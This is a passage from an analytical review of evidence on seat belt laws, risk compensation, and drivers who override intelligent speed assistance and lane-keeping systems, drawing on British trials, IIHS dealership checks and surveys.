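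American data do not show the same acceleration. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, tracked belt use and traffic deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They looked for larger gains at high levels of use and found none. Their preferred model implies that each percentage point increase in belt use saves more lives when use is low. One possible reason for the conflict is that belt use in American states was still too low to include many of the drivers who comply last. Even in 1998, the highest state figure was California's 89%, while Japan eventually passed 90%.

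States that tightened their laws provide another test. Under "secondary" enforcement, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, whereas "primary" enforcement lets them stop it for the belt alone. Switching from secondary to primary raised belt use by about 13 percentage points, and the new users had ignored the weaker law. In the states with figures for both dates, use rose from 63% to 73% on average. By Evans's equation, that increase would reduce deaths by about 6%. Cohen and Einav estimated a 3% reduction, with a margin of error that includes both 6% and no effect.

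Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, by which time another 21 states had switched to the stronger law. The added benefit was still small and statistically insignificant. There is therefore good evidence that dangerous drivers comply late, but only weak evidence that getting them to wear belts saves especially many lives. Belts may protect these drivers less because their crashes are more severe, or the most dangerous of them may have ignored the stronger law too.

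### Whether belted drivers took more risks

Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) studied the American rules that required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices, years before any state made people wear belts. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would be 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers' reactions and other offsets had cancelled almost all of this benefit. The devices saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

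Critics mostly attacked Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to his grouping of different kinds of death and his use of indirect measures. In Robertson's corrected model, the rules reduced deaths and the sign of riskier driving disappeared. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* describes an attempt to rebuild Peltzman's equations, which proved unstable. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but its effect was far smaller than the engineering benefit.

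In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still holds that every safety rule provokes some offsetting response, and notes that his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the effect.

#### Deaths outside the car

The best evidence for risk compensation came from the British law. Harvey and Durbin found that pedestrian deaths rose by 8% and cyclist deaths by 13% after it took effect, both on the borderline of statistical significance. Serious injuries, a steadier measure because they are far more numerous, hardly changed for pedestrians and rose by a statistically insignificant 5% for cyclists. Partly because of this mismatch, Harvey and Durbin were reluctant to attribute the extra deaths to drivers' behaviour. In the first eight American states with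 belt laws, Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988) found that front-seat deaths fell by 8.7%, while deaths in the back seat and outside the car did not change.

Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. A simple comparison of states makes belts look harmful, because people tend to wear them when and where driving is dangerous. States with more belt use have more deaths, both inside and outside cars, which can lead a researcher to find compensation where there may be none. Cohen and Einav instead compared each state only with itself over time, then used the dates of seat belt laws to isolate the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. They reasoned that politics, not a rise in deaths, decided when a law passed.

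In one version of the analysis, however, primary enforcement laws were associated with about 8% more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The increase disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav did not explain it. There were about 5,000 such deaths a year, compared with 35,000 deaths inside cars, which the same laws reduced by about 6%. If the increase was real, it would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars.

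Anderson and colleagues found that this increase was no longer statistically significant with the longer run of data. Their main estimates show no effect on people outside cars, but a few alternative calculations show one. For example, when they gave populous states more weight, switching to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. The average effect is probably small, though these studies cannot establish that it is zero.

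Italy may be an exception. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied its points licence, under which each offence takes points from a driver's limited stock. They argue that drivers used their points on the offences they found most rewarding and saved points by wearing belts. Accidents fell overall, but the belt rule was the only one that drivers obeyed more, and they found significant offsetting effects on deaths outside cars and on the amount of driving. The penalty system itself gave drivers a reason to trade one kind of safety for another, so the study is poor evidence about how a belt on its own affects behaviour.

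#### Watching people drive with and without belts

Evans and two colleagues compared how closely drivers followed the car ahead in Ontario, where a law had raised belt use from 14% to 51%, and in Michigan, which had no law. They found no sign that people who buckled up because of the law took more risks. Other researchers measured speeds, following distances, turns and reactions to yellow lights in Newfoundland before and after its law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, and also found no increase in risk taking. In a third study, people drove a go-kart around a track, and some put on or took off a belt halfway through. Evans thought the results ruled out a change in speed of more than about 2% either way, though he doubted that a go-kart track reveals much about everyday driving.

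The Dutch motorway experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Janssen ran it to find out why the Dutch belt law had reduced deaths less than expected. Non-wearers made the motorway trips described earlier both with and without a belt. The drivers also did a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. For the follow-up, he assigned the same wearers and non-wearers to four treatments, one of which promised a considerable reward for going a year without an accident.

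Emous (1990), in *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* ("Motorist with belt feels safe and drives less safely"), reports Janssen's conclusion that feeling safe in a belt makes people drive faster and less safely. This is the most direct evidence for compensation in the belt literature, because the same people drove with and without the belt. But the drivers knew that researchers were studying them, and driving somewhat faster does not necessarily cancel the belt's whole safety benefit.

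Newly belted drivers would have to crash 72% more often to cancel the benefit completely. Evans points out that insurers would have noticed an increase close to that, and that even a fifth of it would have raised premiums by around 15%. In the chapter published by Science Serving Society, he puts f, the measure of users' reaction introduced earlier, between −0.1 and 0.2 for belt laws. A value of −0.1 means about 7% more crashes among new wearers, while 0.2 means that they became more careful.

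### How much of the shortfall each explanation accounts for

Running Evans's equation with and without selection gives forecasts that can be compared with what happened. Observers count belts by day, so he also tried adjusting for night driving by assuming that true use was 90% of the observed rate.

| Law | Observed belt use | Forecast without selection | Forecast with selection | With selection and lower night use | Actual fall in deaths |
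|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US states with laws | 16% to 45% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 8.5% | 6–9% |
| US, secondary enforcement | 16% to 40% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| US, primary enforcement | 16% to 55% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| UK | 40% to 90% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 21.2% | about 20% |

*Falls in deaths among the people each law covered, calculated from Evans's equations with belts preventing 41% of deaths.*

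Selection between drivers accounts for between half and three quarters of the shortfall in the United States, but none of it in the UK. Four in ten British drivers already wore belts before the law, and on Evans's curve they were the careful ones. The drivers who began wearing belts because of the law were therefore riskier than average, which raises the forecast of the law's benefit. A law that reaches nearly everyone recovers most of the benefit lost when riskier drivers don't wear belts.

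Lower belt use at night, which is selection between occasions, accounts for about another quarter of the American shortfall and most of the British one. Belt use does drop at night, but this estimate is less secure because Evans chose the size of the adjustment after comparing his forecasts with the actual results. He first tried 80% of the observed rate, which made most of the forecasts too low, and then found that 90% fitted well.

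That leaves between almost nothing and about a quarter of the shortfall to be explained by risk compensation and errors in the data together. Dee's work shrinks that share further, because if the laws raised belt use less than people thought, the forecasts were too high.

Cohen and Einav's figures allow a separate check. They estimate that secondary laws raised seat belt use by 11 percentage points and primary laws by 22, from an average starting level of 31%. When Evans's equation accounts for selection, it predicts that those increases would reduce deaths by 4.0% and 8.5%; without selection, it predicts 5.2% and 10.3%. Cohen and Einav found reductions of about 4% and 6%, and Anderson and colleagues, using data from a longer period, estimated that primary laws reduced deaths by 5 to 9%. The estimates for secondary laws are less certain because the effect almost disappears under one newer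 statistical method.

### How far seat belts resemble automated safeguards

Repealing a motorcycle helmet law is a closer parallel to adding an override button than passing a belt law is, because it gives people a choice instead of removing one. From 1976, just over half of the American states repealed their helmet laws, and Evans and a colleague found that motorcyclists' deaths rose by 25%, plus or minus 4 points, compared with the states that kept the law. Evans's equation gives an increase of 18%, with or without selection. Letting people opt out therefore led to somewhat more deaths than he expected, though his estimates of helmet use were rough.

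Seat belts reduce injuries but don't prevent crashes, so someone who refuses to wear one mostly endangers himself. A speed limiter also protects pedestrians, and it probably has the largest effect on the fastest drivers, whereas belts are least effective in the most violent crashes. Selective override could therefore reduce the safety benefits of speed limiters more than selective recruitment reduced those of belt laws, even if the same drivers refuse both.

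Drivers who leave a belt off are also not overruling a machine's judgement. Except in the 1974 American cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled up, the belts in these studies did nothing until someone fastened them, and they gave no advice that could be wrong on a particular trip. Belts do occasionally make an injury worse, but a driver cannot know in advance which crash that will be, so we can learn almost nothing from belt research about people who override a safeguard because they have spotted its mistake.

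## Trials of cars that hold drivers to the speed limit

Unlike a seat belt, intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a system that drivers can override, and the car can record each override. For the main British trials, researchers at the University of Leeds and the engineering company MIRA adapted 20 Skodas and lent them to 80 drivers, 20 at a time, for six months each. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes who overrode the system, on which roads, and what happened to speeds.

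Sweden had already run a much larger trial, with about 4,500 vehicles in four towns, but most of the vehicles had only a buzzer. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues explain in *Final Report* (2008) that researchers systematically recorded drivers' speeds in just one town, Lund, where the limiter came on automatically only inside the city. The British cars limited speed on nearly every road their drivers used.

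### How the limiter worked

A computer in the boot stored a map with the speed limit of every road in the trial area, plus the motorways and trunk roads in the rest of Britain. It used satellite positioning to locate the car. When trees, tunnels or tall buildings blocked the signal, it calculated the position from the car's speed and direction. In places with no limit on the map, such as car parks, the dashboard showed two question marks and the driver had full control.

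The limiter began to regulate the throttle at 90% of the speed limit, and the pedal vibrated if the driver pressed it much too hard. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a red button or pushing the pedal all the way down. The limiter came back on when the car slowed below the limit, or sooner if the driver pressed a green button.

The limiter did not hold cars exactly to the speed limit. The engineers left some slack so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on flat or downhill roads. Cars also took a while to slow down after entering a zone with a lower limit. Some of the recorded speeding therefore happened with the limiter on.

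### The drivers and the design

Each driver had the limiter on for four months and drove without it for a month before and a month after. Two of the four trials took place in and around Leeds and two in Leicestershire, which is mostly rural and small-town. In each area, one trial used private motorists and the other used fleet drivers, who were mainly council employees. The analysis covers 79 drivers (44 men and 35 women) and 570,660 km, including 352,109 km driven during the four months with the limiter.

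The researchers excluded anyone who had been convicted of an offence such as drink-driving or had been in more than two accidents in the previous three years. This was sensible when lending out cars, but it removed many of the people whose overrides would matter most. The trials therefore measure selective override among fairly ordinary drivers, and probably understate it for the whole population.

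Before the trial, the drivers also filled in a questionnaire about whether they meant to break speed limits. Lai and colleagues called those who scored above the median "intenders" and the rest "non-intenders".

### Who overrode, and on which roads

Drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance they covered in the ISA months. The share was highest, at 16.3%, on 70 mph roads (motorways and fast dual carriageways). It was 8.1% on 30 mph roads, 7.7% on 40 mph roads and 7.0% on 50 mph roads. On 60 mph roads, mostly country roads with one lane each way, it was 1.3%, because bends and traffic kept most drivers below the limit. The share in 20 mph zones was 13.3%, but that figure comes from only about 1,000 km of driving, and half the participants never entered such a zone.

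| Drivers | All roads | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.2% | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Women | 6.8% | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Under 40 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| 40 and over | 7.5% | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Intenders | 10.5% | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Non-intenders | 8.1% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 9.4% | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Fleet drivers | 9.1% | 5.5% | 19.6% |

*Share of distance driven with the limiter overridden, from Lai and colleagues. The figures for all roads are calculated from their distances and override rates for each speed limit.*

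Men overrode the limiter more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones, on both kinds of road. Men and younger drivers also drove a larger share of their distance above the speed limit when they had no limiter. These percentages pool all the kilometres driven by each group, so a few people who drove and overrode a lot could account for much of a difference between groups.

The pattern does not hold on all roads for drivers who said they meant to speed. They overrode far more than the others on 70 mph roads, about as much on 30 mph roads, and slightly less on 40 mph roads (6.9% against 8.5%). Lai and colleagues suggest that these drivers chose where to speed rather than driving aggressively all the time. The questionnaire may also be a poor guide to who is dangerous. Stated intention explained only 11% of the variation in how much people sped, and splitting a group at the median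 puts people with almost identical scores in different groups.

Fleet drivers overrode about half as much as private motorists on 30 mph roads, but more on 70 mph roads. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) also describes the project's test of a limiter in a delivery truck with one regular driver. He disliked the system from the start, trusted it less over time and said he would not want it in his truck even if he could choose when to use it. Yet he overrode it for less than 0.5% of the distance he drove on each type of road. One driver on a fixed parcel route is weak evidence, but his case suggests that what people say about a device may not predict how much they override it.

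Drivers also generally overrode the system more often as they got used to it. Lai and colleagues counted overrides in successive blocks of 500 km and found no consistent point at which the rise levelled off. Override rates in cars that people own for years could therefore be higher than the four-month average.

### Less use by the fastest drivers, but less speeding by everyone

Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most needed the limiter tended to use it least. They also found that it reduced speeding among men and women, younger and older drivers, private and fleet drivers, and both those who intended to speed and those who did not. These results include distance driven with the limiter overridden.

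| Measure | Before ISA | With ISA | After ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the limit, 30 mph roads | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Distance above the limit, 70 mph roads | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| 85th percentile speed, 30 mph roads | 34.7 mph | 32.2 mph | 34.8 mph |
| 85th percentile speed, 70 mph roads | 78.0 mph | 73.7 mph | 76.9 mph |

*Averages for all drivers, from Lai and colleagues. Drivers covered 85% of their distance at or below the 85th percentile speed.*

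Speeding returned almost completely once the limiter was off again, which is good evidence that the limiter caused the drop. The limiter appeared to reduce speeds more among men than women, and more among younger drivers than older ones, even though men and younger drivers overrode it more. These groups sped more to begin with, so there was more speeding to prevent. In the terms used earlier, their u was lower, but their r and e were high enough to make up for it. Someone comparing only override rates would have concluded that the limiter helped the riskiest groups least.

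On 30 mph roads, the share of distance driven above the limit fell only from 39.5% to 35.0%, although drivers overrode the limiter just 8% of the time. Most of the remaining speeding happened without an override. Even if drivers sped on every overridden kilometre, those kilometres would account for less than a quarter of the distance above the limit. The rest came from slack in the limiter. Cars could creep over the limit, but the limiter mostly stopped them going far above it.

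Some of that creep came from a change in behaviour. Without ISA, many drivers kept to the limit by watching the speedometer, which reads high and could show 33 mph at a true 30 mph. With ISA, most of them relied on the feel of the throttle, so some ended up slightly over the limit. This is a mild form of the reaction that risk compensation theory predicts, although the drivers may simply have trusted the limiter to be exact.

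The pattern of speeds below the limit did not change, so there was no sign that drivers made up lost time by going faster in places where they used to stay under the limit. In questionnaires, they also reported fewer driving errors and violations as the trial went on.

The cars also recorded sudden, severe braking, which can indicate a near miss. There were 19 such events in 308,320 km with the limiter working and 24 in 242,860 km without it. The second figure includes driving with the limiter overridden, and subtracting the months without ISA leaves 3 events in about 31,600 km of overrides. That is a little under 10 per 100,000 km, almost the same as in the months without ISA, compared with about 6 when the limiter was working. Three events are far too few to settle anything, and no video exists to confirm that they were near misses, but the rate fits the assumption that drivers who override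 are roughly as safe as they would have been in an ordinary car.

### Do individual speeders use it less?

Comparing large groups can hide the few drivers who cause most of the danger. Jamson looked at individuals instead, in two small experiments that ran before the main trials. Ten people drove a simulator and eight others drove a real car on a 70 km route near Leeds. After a first drive without ISA, the simulator group repeated the route three times and the road group twice, with a limiter that prompted them to accept or reject it at every change of speed limit.

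Jamson ranked the drivers by how much of the time they went at least 10% over the limit, ranked them again by how much of the time they kept the limiter on, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the worst speeder used the limiter least, the next worst second least, and so on, while zero would mean no relationship. The correlation was −0.05 in the simulator and −0.43 on the road.

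The paper marks the second figure as statistically significant, and Jamson concluded that the drivers who would benefit from ISA are the ones who choose not to use it. But eight drivers are too few for a correlation of −0.43 to be significant. The usual test statistic is

t = r × √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

where r here is the correlation and n is the number of drivers. With r at −0.43 and n at 8, t is about −1.17. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, about 29% of the time. To pass the conventional 5% threshold, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.71. Counting each person's three drives as separate observations would make −0.43 look significant, but three drives by the same person are not independent evidence about who uses a limiter.

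The two results do not contradict each other either. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.87 to 0.39 for the road study and from −0.66 to 0.60 for the simulator. Both intervals are compatible with a strong tendency for speeders to avoid the limiter, and with no tendency at all. Most simulator drivers' use of the limiter also varied by about 40 percentage points from one drive to the next, which would make any real difference between drivers harder to detect.

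Jamson's evidence on when drivers turned the limiter off is more informative. On the road, drivers kept it on for about 60% of the time. When it was off, they mostly stayed below the limit anyway, so they lost no protection. The exception was a rural 30 mph zone just after a 60 mph stretch, where they used the limiter only about 30% of the time and sped as much as they had without it. They said the traffic behind was pressing them to go faster. On urban 30 mph roads, where heavier traffic gave drivers less reason to turn the limiter off, the time spent at least 10% over the limit fell from 18% to 13%.

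### What the overrides cost in safety

The main trials were too small to measure crashes, so Carsten and colleagues estimated them. They took the speeds the cars had recorded and applied published formulas that relate speed to crash risk. Researchers disagree about these formulas, so the team used three combinations of them. They then compared a Britain in which every vehicle had the overridable limiter with one in which every vehicle had a limiter that drivers could not override.

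| Combination of formulas | Fewer injury crashes with override | Fewer injury crashes without override | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (the researchers' preferred set) | 15% | 40% | 38% |
| Second | 43% | 64% | 67% |
| Third | 20% | 34% | 57% |

*Estimates for 30 mph roads with every vehicle fitted. The last column is calculated from the unrounded estimates of Carsten and colleagues.*

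On 30 mph roads, drivers overrode the system for 8% of the distance, which removed between a third and three fifths of the estimated gain. On 70 mph roads, they overrode it for 16% of the distance, which removed about half the estimated gain under all three combinations.

Applying the earlier formula for k to kilometres instead of people implies that, to produce these losses, a kilometre driven with the limiter overridden on a 30 mph road must have carried between 6 and 19 times as much preventable harm as one driven with it on. On a 70 mph road, the ratio was about 5. Ratios this high are plausible because people override a speed limiter mainly when it would otherwise slow them down.

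Differences between the groups of drivers explain very little of the loss. Suppose drivers under 40 were three times as dangerous per kilometre as older drivers. Weighting the override rates by danger would raise the overall rate from 9.3% to about 10.4%. Far more of the loss in these trials came from when drivers chose to override the system than from differences in override rates by sex or age. Individual drivers may differ much more than these groups do, especially if the people the researchers turned away are included.

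The estimated losses are probably too high because of how the researchers estimated the effect of a limiter that drivers can't override. They used the speeds from the trial but left out the distance on which people had overridden. A driver who overrode to do 85 mph on an empty motorway would have driven that stretch at about 70 mph with a compulsory limiter. Leaving out such stretches gives too much weight to slow driving in traffic, which makes a compulsory limiter look safer than it would be. The estimates also rely entirely on the speed formulas. The share of the gain kept on 30 mph roads is nearly twice as large under the most favourable set of formulas as under the least favourable.

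### Forecasts for 2010 to 2070

The same researchers forecast how ISA would affect fatal crashes in Britain over 60 years. They expected about 15,400 (10%) fewer than without ISA if the government left it to the market, and about 43,300 (26%) fewer if the government required vehicles to have it and later removed the override.

The gap between 10% and 26% can't be attributed to overriding alone, because the scenarios also differ in which device people have and how soon they get it. In the market scenario, most cars at first have only a version that displays the limit and sounds a warning. By 2020 every older car has this version too, while limiters spread slowly as people buy new cars. Using their preferred formulas, the researchers estimate that on 30 mph roads the warning prevents 0.3% of injury crashes, compared with 15% for the overridable limiter. In the other scenario, a law requires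 new vehicles to have an overridable limiter and owners to add one to older vehicles. Drivers lose the override only in 2045, once 99% of vehicles have the device.

From 2045, fatal crashes in that scenario are 42% lower each year than they would be without ISA. In the market scenario, the reduction reaches only 16% by 2070, even though every vehicle has some form of ISA by then. The table above better isolates the effect of the override, because every vehicle in that comparison has the same limiter and only the ability to override it changes.

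Carsten and colleagues estimated that even the market scenario would be worth its cost, with benefits 1.9 times its costs, compared with 3.2 times for the scenario with compulsory use.

### Overtaking without an override

To find out whether drivers need the override to overtake safely, Carsten and colleagues put 26 people in a driving simulator. Each person came twice, driving once with a limiter they could override and once with one they could not. They followed a slow car along a country road with one lane each way, which widened in places to give them a short second lane. Each drive included ten chances to overtake, half of them with the limiter active.

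With the overridable limiter, people overtook as often as they did without ISA, because they simply overrode it. With the other limiter, they made almost half as many attempts, and successful attempts fell by 59%. The attempts that remained were worse in several ways:

- Drivers had to give up more often, probably because they were running out of road.
- When they strayed into the hatched area where the extra lane ended, they stayed there about a second longer.
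- They tended to pull back in more sharply, up to 20 metres closer to the car they had passed.

The last of these is only a trend, because there were too few completed manoeuvres to test it properly. The reason for all three seems to be that drivers without a limiter passed the slow car about 10 mph faster and so spent less time in the wrong place.

Whether the compulsory limiter made overtaking safer overall depends on how much more dangerous the remaining attempts became. If the number of attempts halves, each one has to become twice as dangerous for the total danger to stay the same. The experiment measured gaps and seconds, not crashes, so it cannot show whether the risk per attempt doubled. The participants also had only a few drives to get used to the limiter, and drivers might learn to judge overtaking better after months with one. Overtaking at higher speed also carries the risk of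 losing control of the car.

Overtaking can explain only a small part of how drivers used the override in the road trials, although it is a good reason to have one. Overtaking into oncoming traffic is mainly a problem on country roads with one lane each way. The 60 mph roads, which are mostly of this kind, accounted for only about 2% of the distance driven with the system overridden. About half of that distance was on 70 mph roads, where oncoming traffic is on a separate carriageway, and another third was on 30 mph roads, where a faster car is most dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists.

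## Which drivers switch assistance off: observed cars and surveys

Drivers in the British trials knew that the car recorded every override, and the researchers had excluded people with bad driving records. To see which settings ordinary owners choose when nobody is watching, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, checked cars that customers brought to dealerships for service.

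### Settings in cars brought in for service

In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) report that 51% of 983 cars from nine manufacturers had their lane systems switched on in 2016. A lane system warns a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, steers or brakes the car back into it, or does both. Owners mostly kept their other systems on. Front crash prevention, which warns of a collision ahead and in many cars also brakes, was on in 93% of the cars that had it, and blind spot monitoring in 99%.

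Seven years later, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the check at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. They found that lane systems were at least partly on in 87% of 2,384 cars.

| Manufacturer | Cars checked | Warning or steering on | Steering on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% |
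| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% |

*Lane systems in 2023, from Cox and colleagues. "Steering" includes light braking on one side, and the last column leaves out 22 cars that could only warn.*

Mazda and Volvo owners hardly ever switched the lane system off, and their cars made up 60% of the sample because the team spent longer at those dealerships. The system was on in 73% of cars from the other four brands combined. The rise since 2016 is still real, because use went up among Ford, Honda and Volvo owners taken separately.

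Few owners could still switch off front crash prevention permanently. Most of the carmakers had removed the option or made automatic braking turn back on whenever the car started, so the researchers could check only 293 cars. Automatic braking was on in 93% of them. The main exception was Ford's F-150 pickup, which keeps an off switch in case the owner mounts equipment such as a snowplough on the front. The system was off in 14% of the F-150s.

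At these rates of use, drivers who switch assistance off would have to be much riskier than everyone else to remove much of the safety gain. By the formula given earlier, the 13% with their lane systems off would have to be about 6.5 times as risky as the other drivers to remove half of it. If the true share is nearer the 27% in the four less popular cases, they would have to be only 2.6 times as risky.

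### Why more drivers left lane systems on

In 2016, most lane systems could only warn. By 2023, 99% of the cars in the sample could also steer or brake themselves back into the lane. Cox and colleagues estimate that drivers were 54% more likely to leave such a system on than one that only warned, but the sample included only 22 warning-only cars. Twelve were Mazdas, all with the system on, and ten were Hyundais, of which one had it on. In the 2016 study, which included many more warning-only cars, the difference was 35%.

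Carmakers also replaced beeps with vibrations. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), warnings that drivers felt were on in 54% of cars in the first study, compared with 46% for those they heard. In the second study, the two brands that still relied mainly on sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest use, though their owners may differ from Volvo owners in other ways.

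The lane system also became harder to turn off. In 2016, one model, the Volvo XC90, required several menu steps to do it, and 86% of those cars had the system on. Slightly more than half of the cars in the second study worked this way. The lane system was on in 93% of them, compared with 81% of cars with a simple button. After allowing for brand, age and mileage, the researchers put the difference at 15%. Some Mazdas complicate the comparison because they have both a menu for the lasting setting and a button that disables several systems until the next start. The researchers recorded only the menu setting, so an owner who presses the button on every drive counts as a user.

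Drivers also seem to leave on the systems that work best. Cox and colleagues cite earlier IIHS tests in which the lane systems that owners most often left on steered sooner and prevented more drifts than those they switched off. So u tends to be higher where e is higher, and counting the cars with systems switched off overstates how much protection drivers gave up.

Whether a speed warning is on depends a lot on the factory setting. A visual warning was on in 70% of cars that could warn of speeding, and a sound was on in 14% of the 763 that could also make one. Only 2% of Mazdas had the sound on, but the manual for at least one Mazda model gives "off" as the factory setting for the warning. These figures don't distinguish owners who turned the sound off from those who never changed the setting.

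### What drivers give as reasons

Owners who had their lane systems off in 2016 were more likely than other owners to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. A June 2025 survey of 2,007 Australian drivers, commissioned by the insurer AAMI, got similar answers. Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research* (2025) reports that 69% of those who had switched something off found the systems annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% said they didn't need the help, and 13% didn't trust it.

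One in five drivers surveyed had switched something off, and 45% of that group had turned down or switched off a lane system. That is about 9% of all the drivers surveyed. The equivalent share for automatic emergency braking was about 3%. Insurance News' *'Eye-opening' study finds drivers disconnecting safety systems* gives the lane-system figure as 45% of drivers, and *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 45% of drivers have turned lane keeping off. If the 2025 figure comes from this survey, it overstates the share of drivers about fivefold.

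The wording of the question can change the answer just as much. In January 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked 1,561 car owners whether they turned off any of five systems at least some of the time, and 54% said yes. The figure was 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane keeping and 34% for emergency braking. Someone who turned off lane keeping once, to get past roadworks, counts the same as someone who turns it off on every trip. We therefore can't use surveys like this to estimate how many hours people drive without these systems, let alone how much harm results.

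Annoyance could produce selective override even if nobody meant to drive dangerously. A lane warning goes off when someone changes lanes without signalling, and a speed warning goes off when someone speeds. Drivers who often do these things hear more warnings, so they have more reason to switch them off.

Roads also trigger warnings that even careful drivers cannot avoid. One owner told Which? that her Hyundai corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed American drivers, who complained of cars that braked or changed lanes abruptly, and of missed exits after roadworks. Some saw no point in using adaptive cruise control in a city, because it did not recognise stop signs and they had to brake and reset it at every block.

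#### When the machine has the wrong limit

Thatcham Research, a British company that tests cars, checked how often three cars displayed the right speed limit when the limit changed. The worst car was wrong at about one change in four and the best at about one in ten (Doyle, 2026, *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*). Some cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 mph and 100 mph.

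These cars do much better on the official measure, which is the share of distance for which the car has the right speed limit. The worst car, which Auto Express identifies as an MG ZS, had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance, just above the 90% European rules require, but at only 74.3% of the changes in limit. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* gives 98% by distance and 90% at changes for the best car. A car can get a long stretch of motorway right and then miss the sign at the edge of a village. That mistake affects little of the total distance, but it happens where the driver looks at the display.

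A driver who ignores a wrong limit is right to override the system. Switching it off for the whole journey is harder to justify on safety grounds, because even the worst of the three cars was right at about three in four changes of speed limit. How much the errors affect the driver depends on what the car does with them. A mistaken beep is a distraction, while a car that links the limit to its cruise control may slow down for no reason. Thatcham's figures make it reasonable to distrust these displays, but they don't show how many of the people who switch off do so because of errors and how many because the display is right and they want to go faster. In the Which? survey, most of those who had disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it.

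### Are they riskier drivers?

Age and sex, which are usually rough guides to risk, made almost no difference to who had lane systems on in 2023. Use was 90% among drivers under 35 and 87% among those aged 55 and over. After adjustment, the gap between women and men was about 1%, with a margin of error of a few points. Younger drivers and men had overridden the speed limiter more in the British trials, so either they resist lane systems less or there was a difference that didn't show up in the insurance records. The researchers took each driver's age and sex from the policy, which may name a parent when a teenager drives the car.

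Cars with the lane system off had covered 35,800 miles on average, compared with 30,600 for the rest. Weighting each car by its mileage lowers the share with the system on from 87% to 85%. Cars that are driven more have more chances to crash, so this is a small amount of selective override.

Drivers who switch off one system also seem more likely to switch off others. Cox and colleagues found that drivers who had their lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have a speed warning on, even after adjusting for brand. If the people who refuse assistance are unusually dangerous drivers, they may be driving without several kinds of it.

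#### What speeders say they would do

*ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a survey of 1,802 American drivers about intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The researchers described one of three versions to each driver: a warning, an accelerator that pushes back, or a limiter. Drivers could switch off any version for the trip, and they could also override the accelerator or the limiter. About 61% of those offered the warning said they would leave it on, compared with 48% for the accelerator and 45% for the limiter. Nearly half of those offered the accelerator or the limiter said they would override it frequently.

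The researchers also sorted people into rare, occasional and frequent speeders by their answers to five questions about their driving. The groups fit people's ticket histories, since frequent speeders made up 23% of the sample but about 59% of those who had received a speeding ticket in the past year.

Frequent speeders were 21% less likely than rare speeders to find ISA acceptable, yet just as likely to say they would leave it on. IIHS's *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024) suggests that they may see its usefulness while having mixed feelings about it. The result could also come from the statistical adjustment. Before comparing the groups, Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for how useful and effective each person thought ISA was, and for whether they would want it if most other cars had it. A speeder who plans to switch ISA off probably also calls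 it useless, so the adjustment removes that part of the difference. The result therefore means that frequent speeders are as likely to say they would leave ISA on as rare speeders who think equally well of it, not that the two groups would use it equally.

Occasional speeders accepted ISA about as readily as rare speeders did but were 18% less likely to say they would leave it on.

If use followed acceptance, selective override would reduce the safety gain only modestly. Suppose 55% of rare speeders left ISA on, and use in the other groups was lower by as much as their acceptance was. About 51% of all drivers would then use it. Weighting drivers by their chance of a ticket, a crude proxy for the harm they cause, lowers the rate of use to 47%. Selection between these three groups would remove about 7% of the gain that a forecaster would expect from the unweighted rate. But the most dangerous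 drivers within the frequent group may refuse ISA far more often than average, and they can't be identified from the survey.

#### Intentions to turn ISA on and to override it
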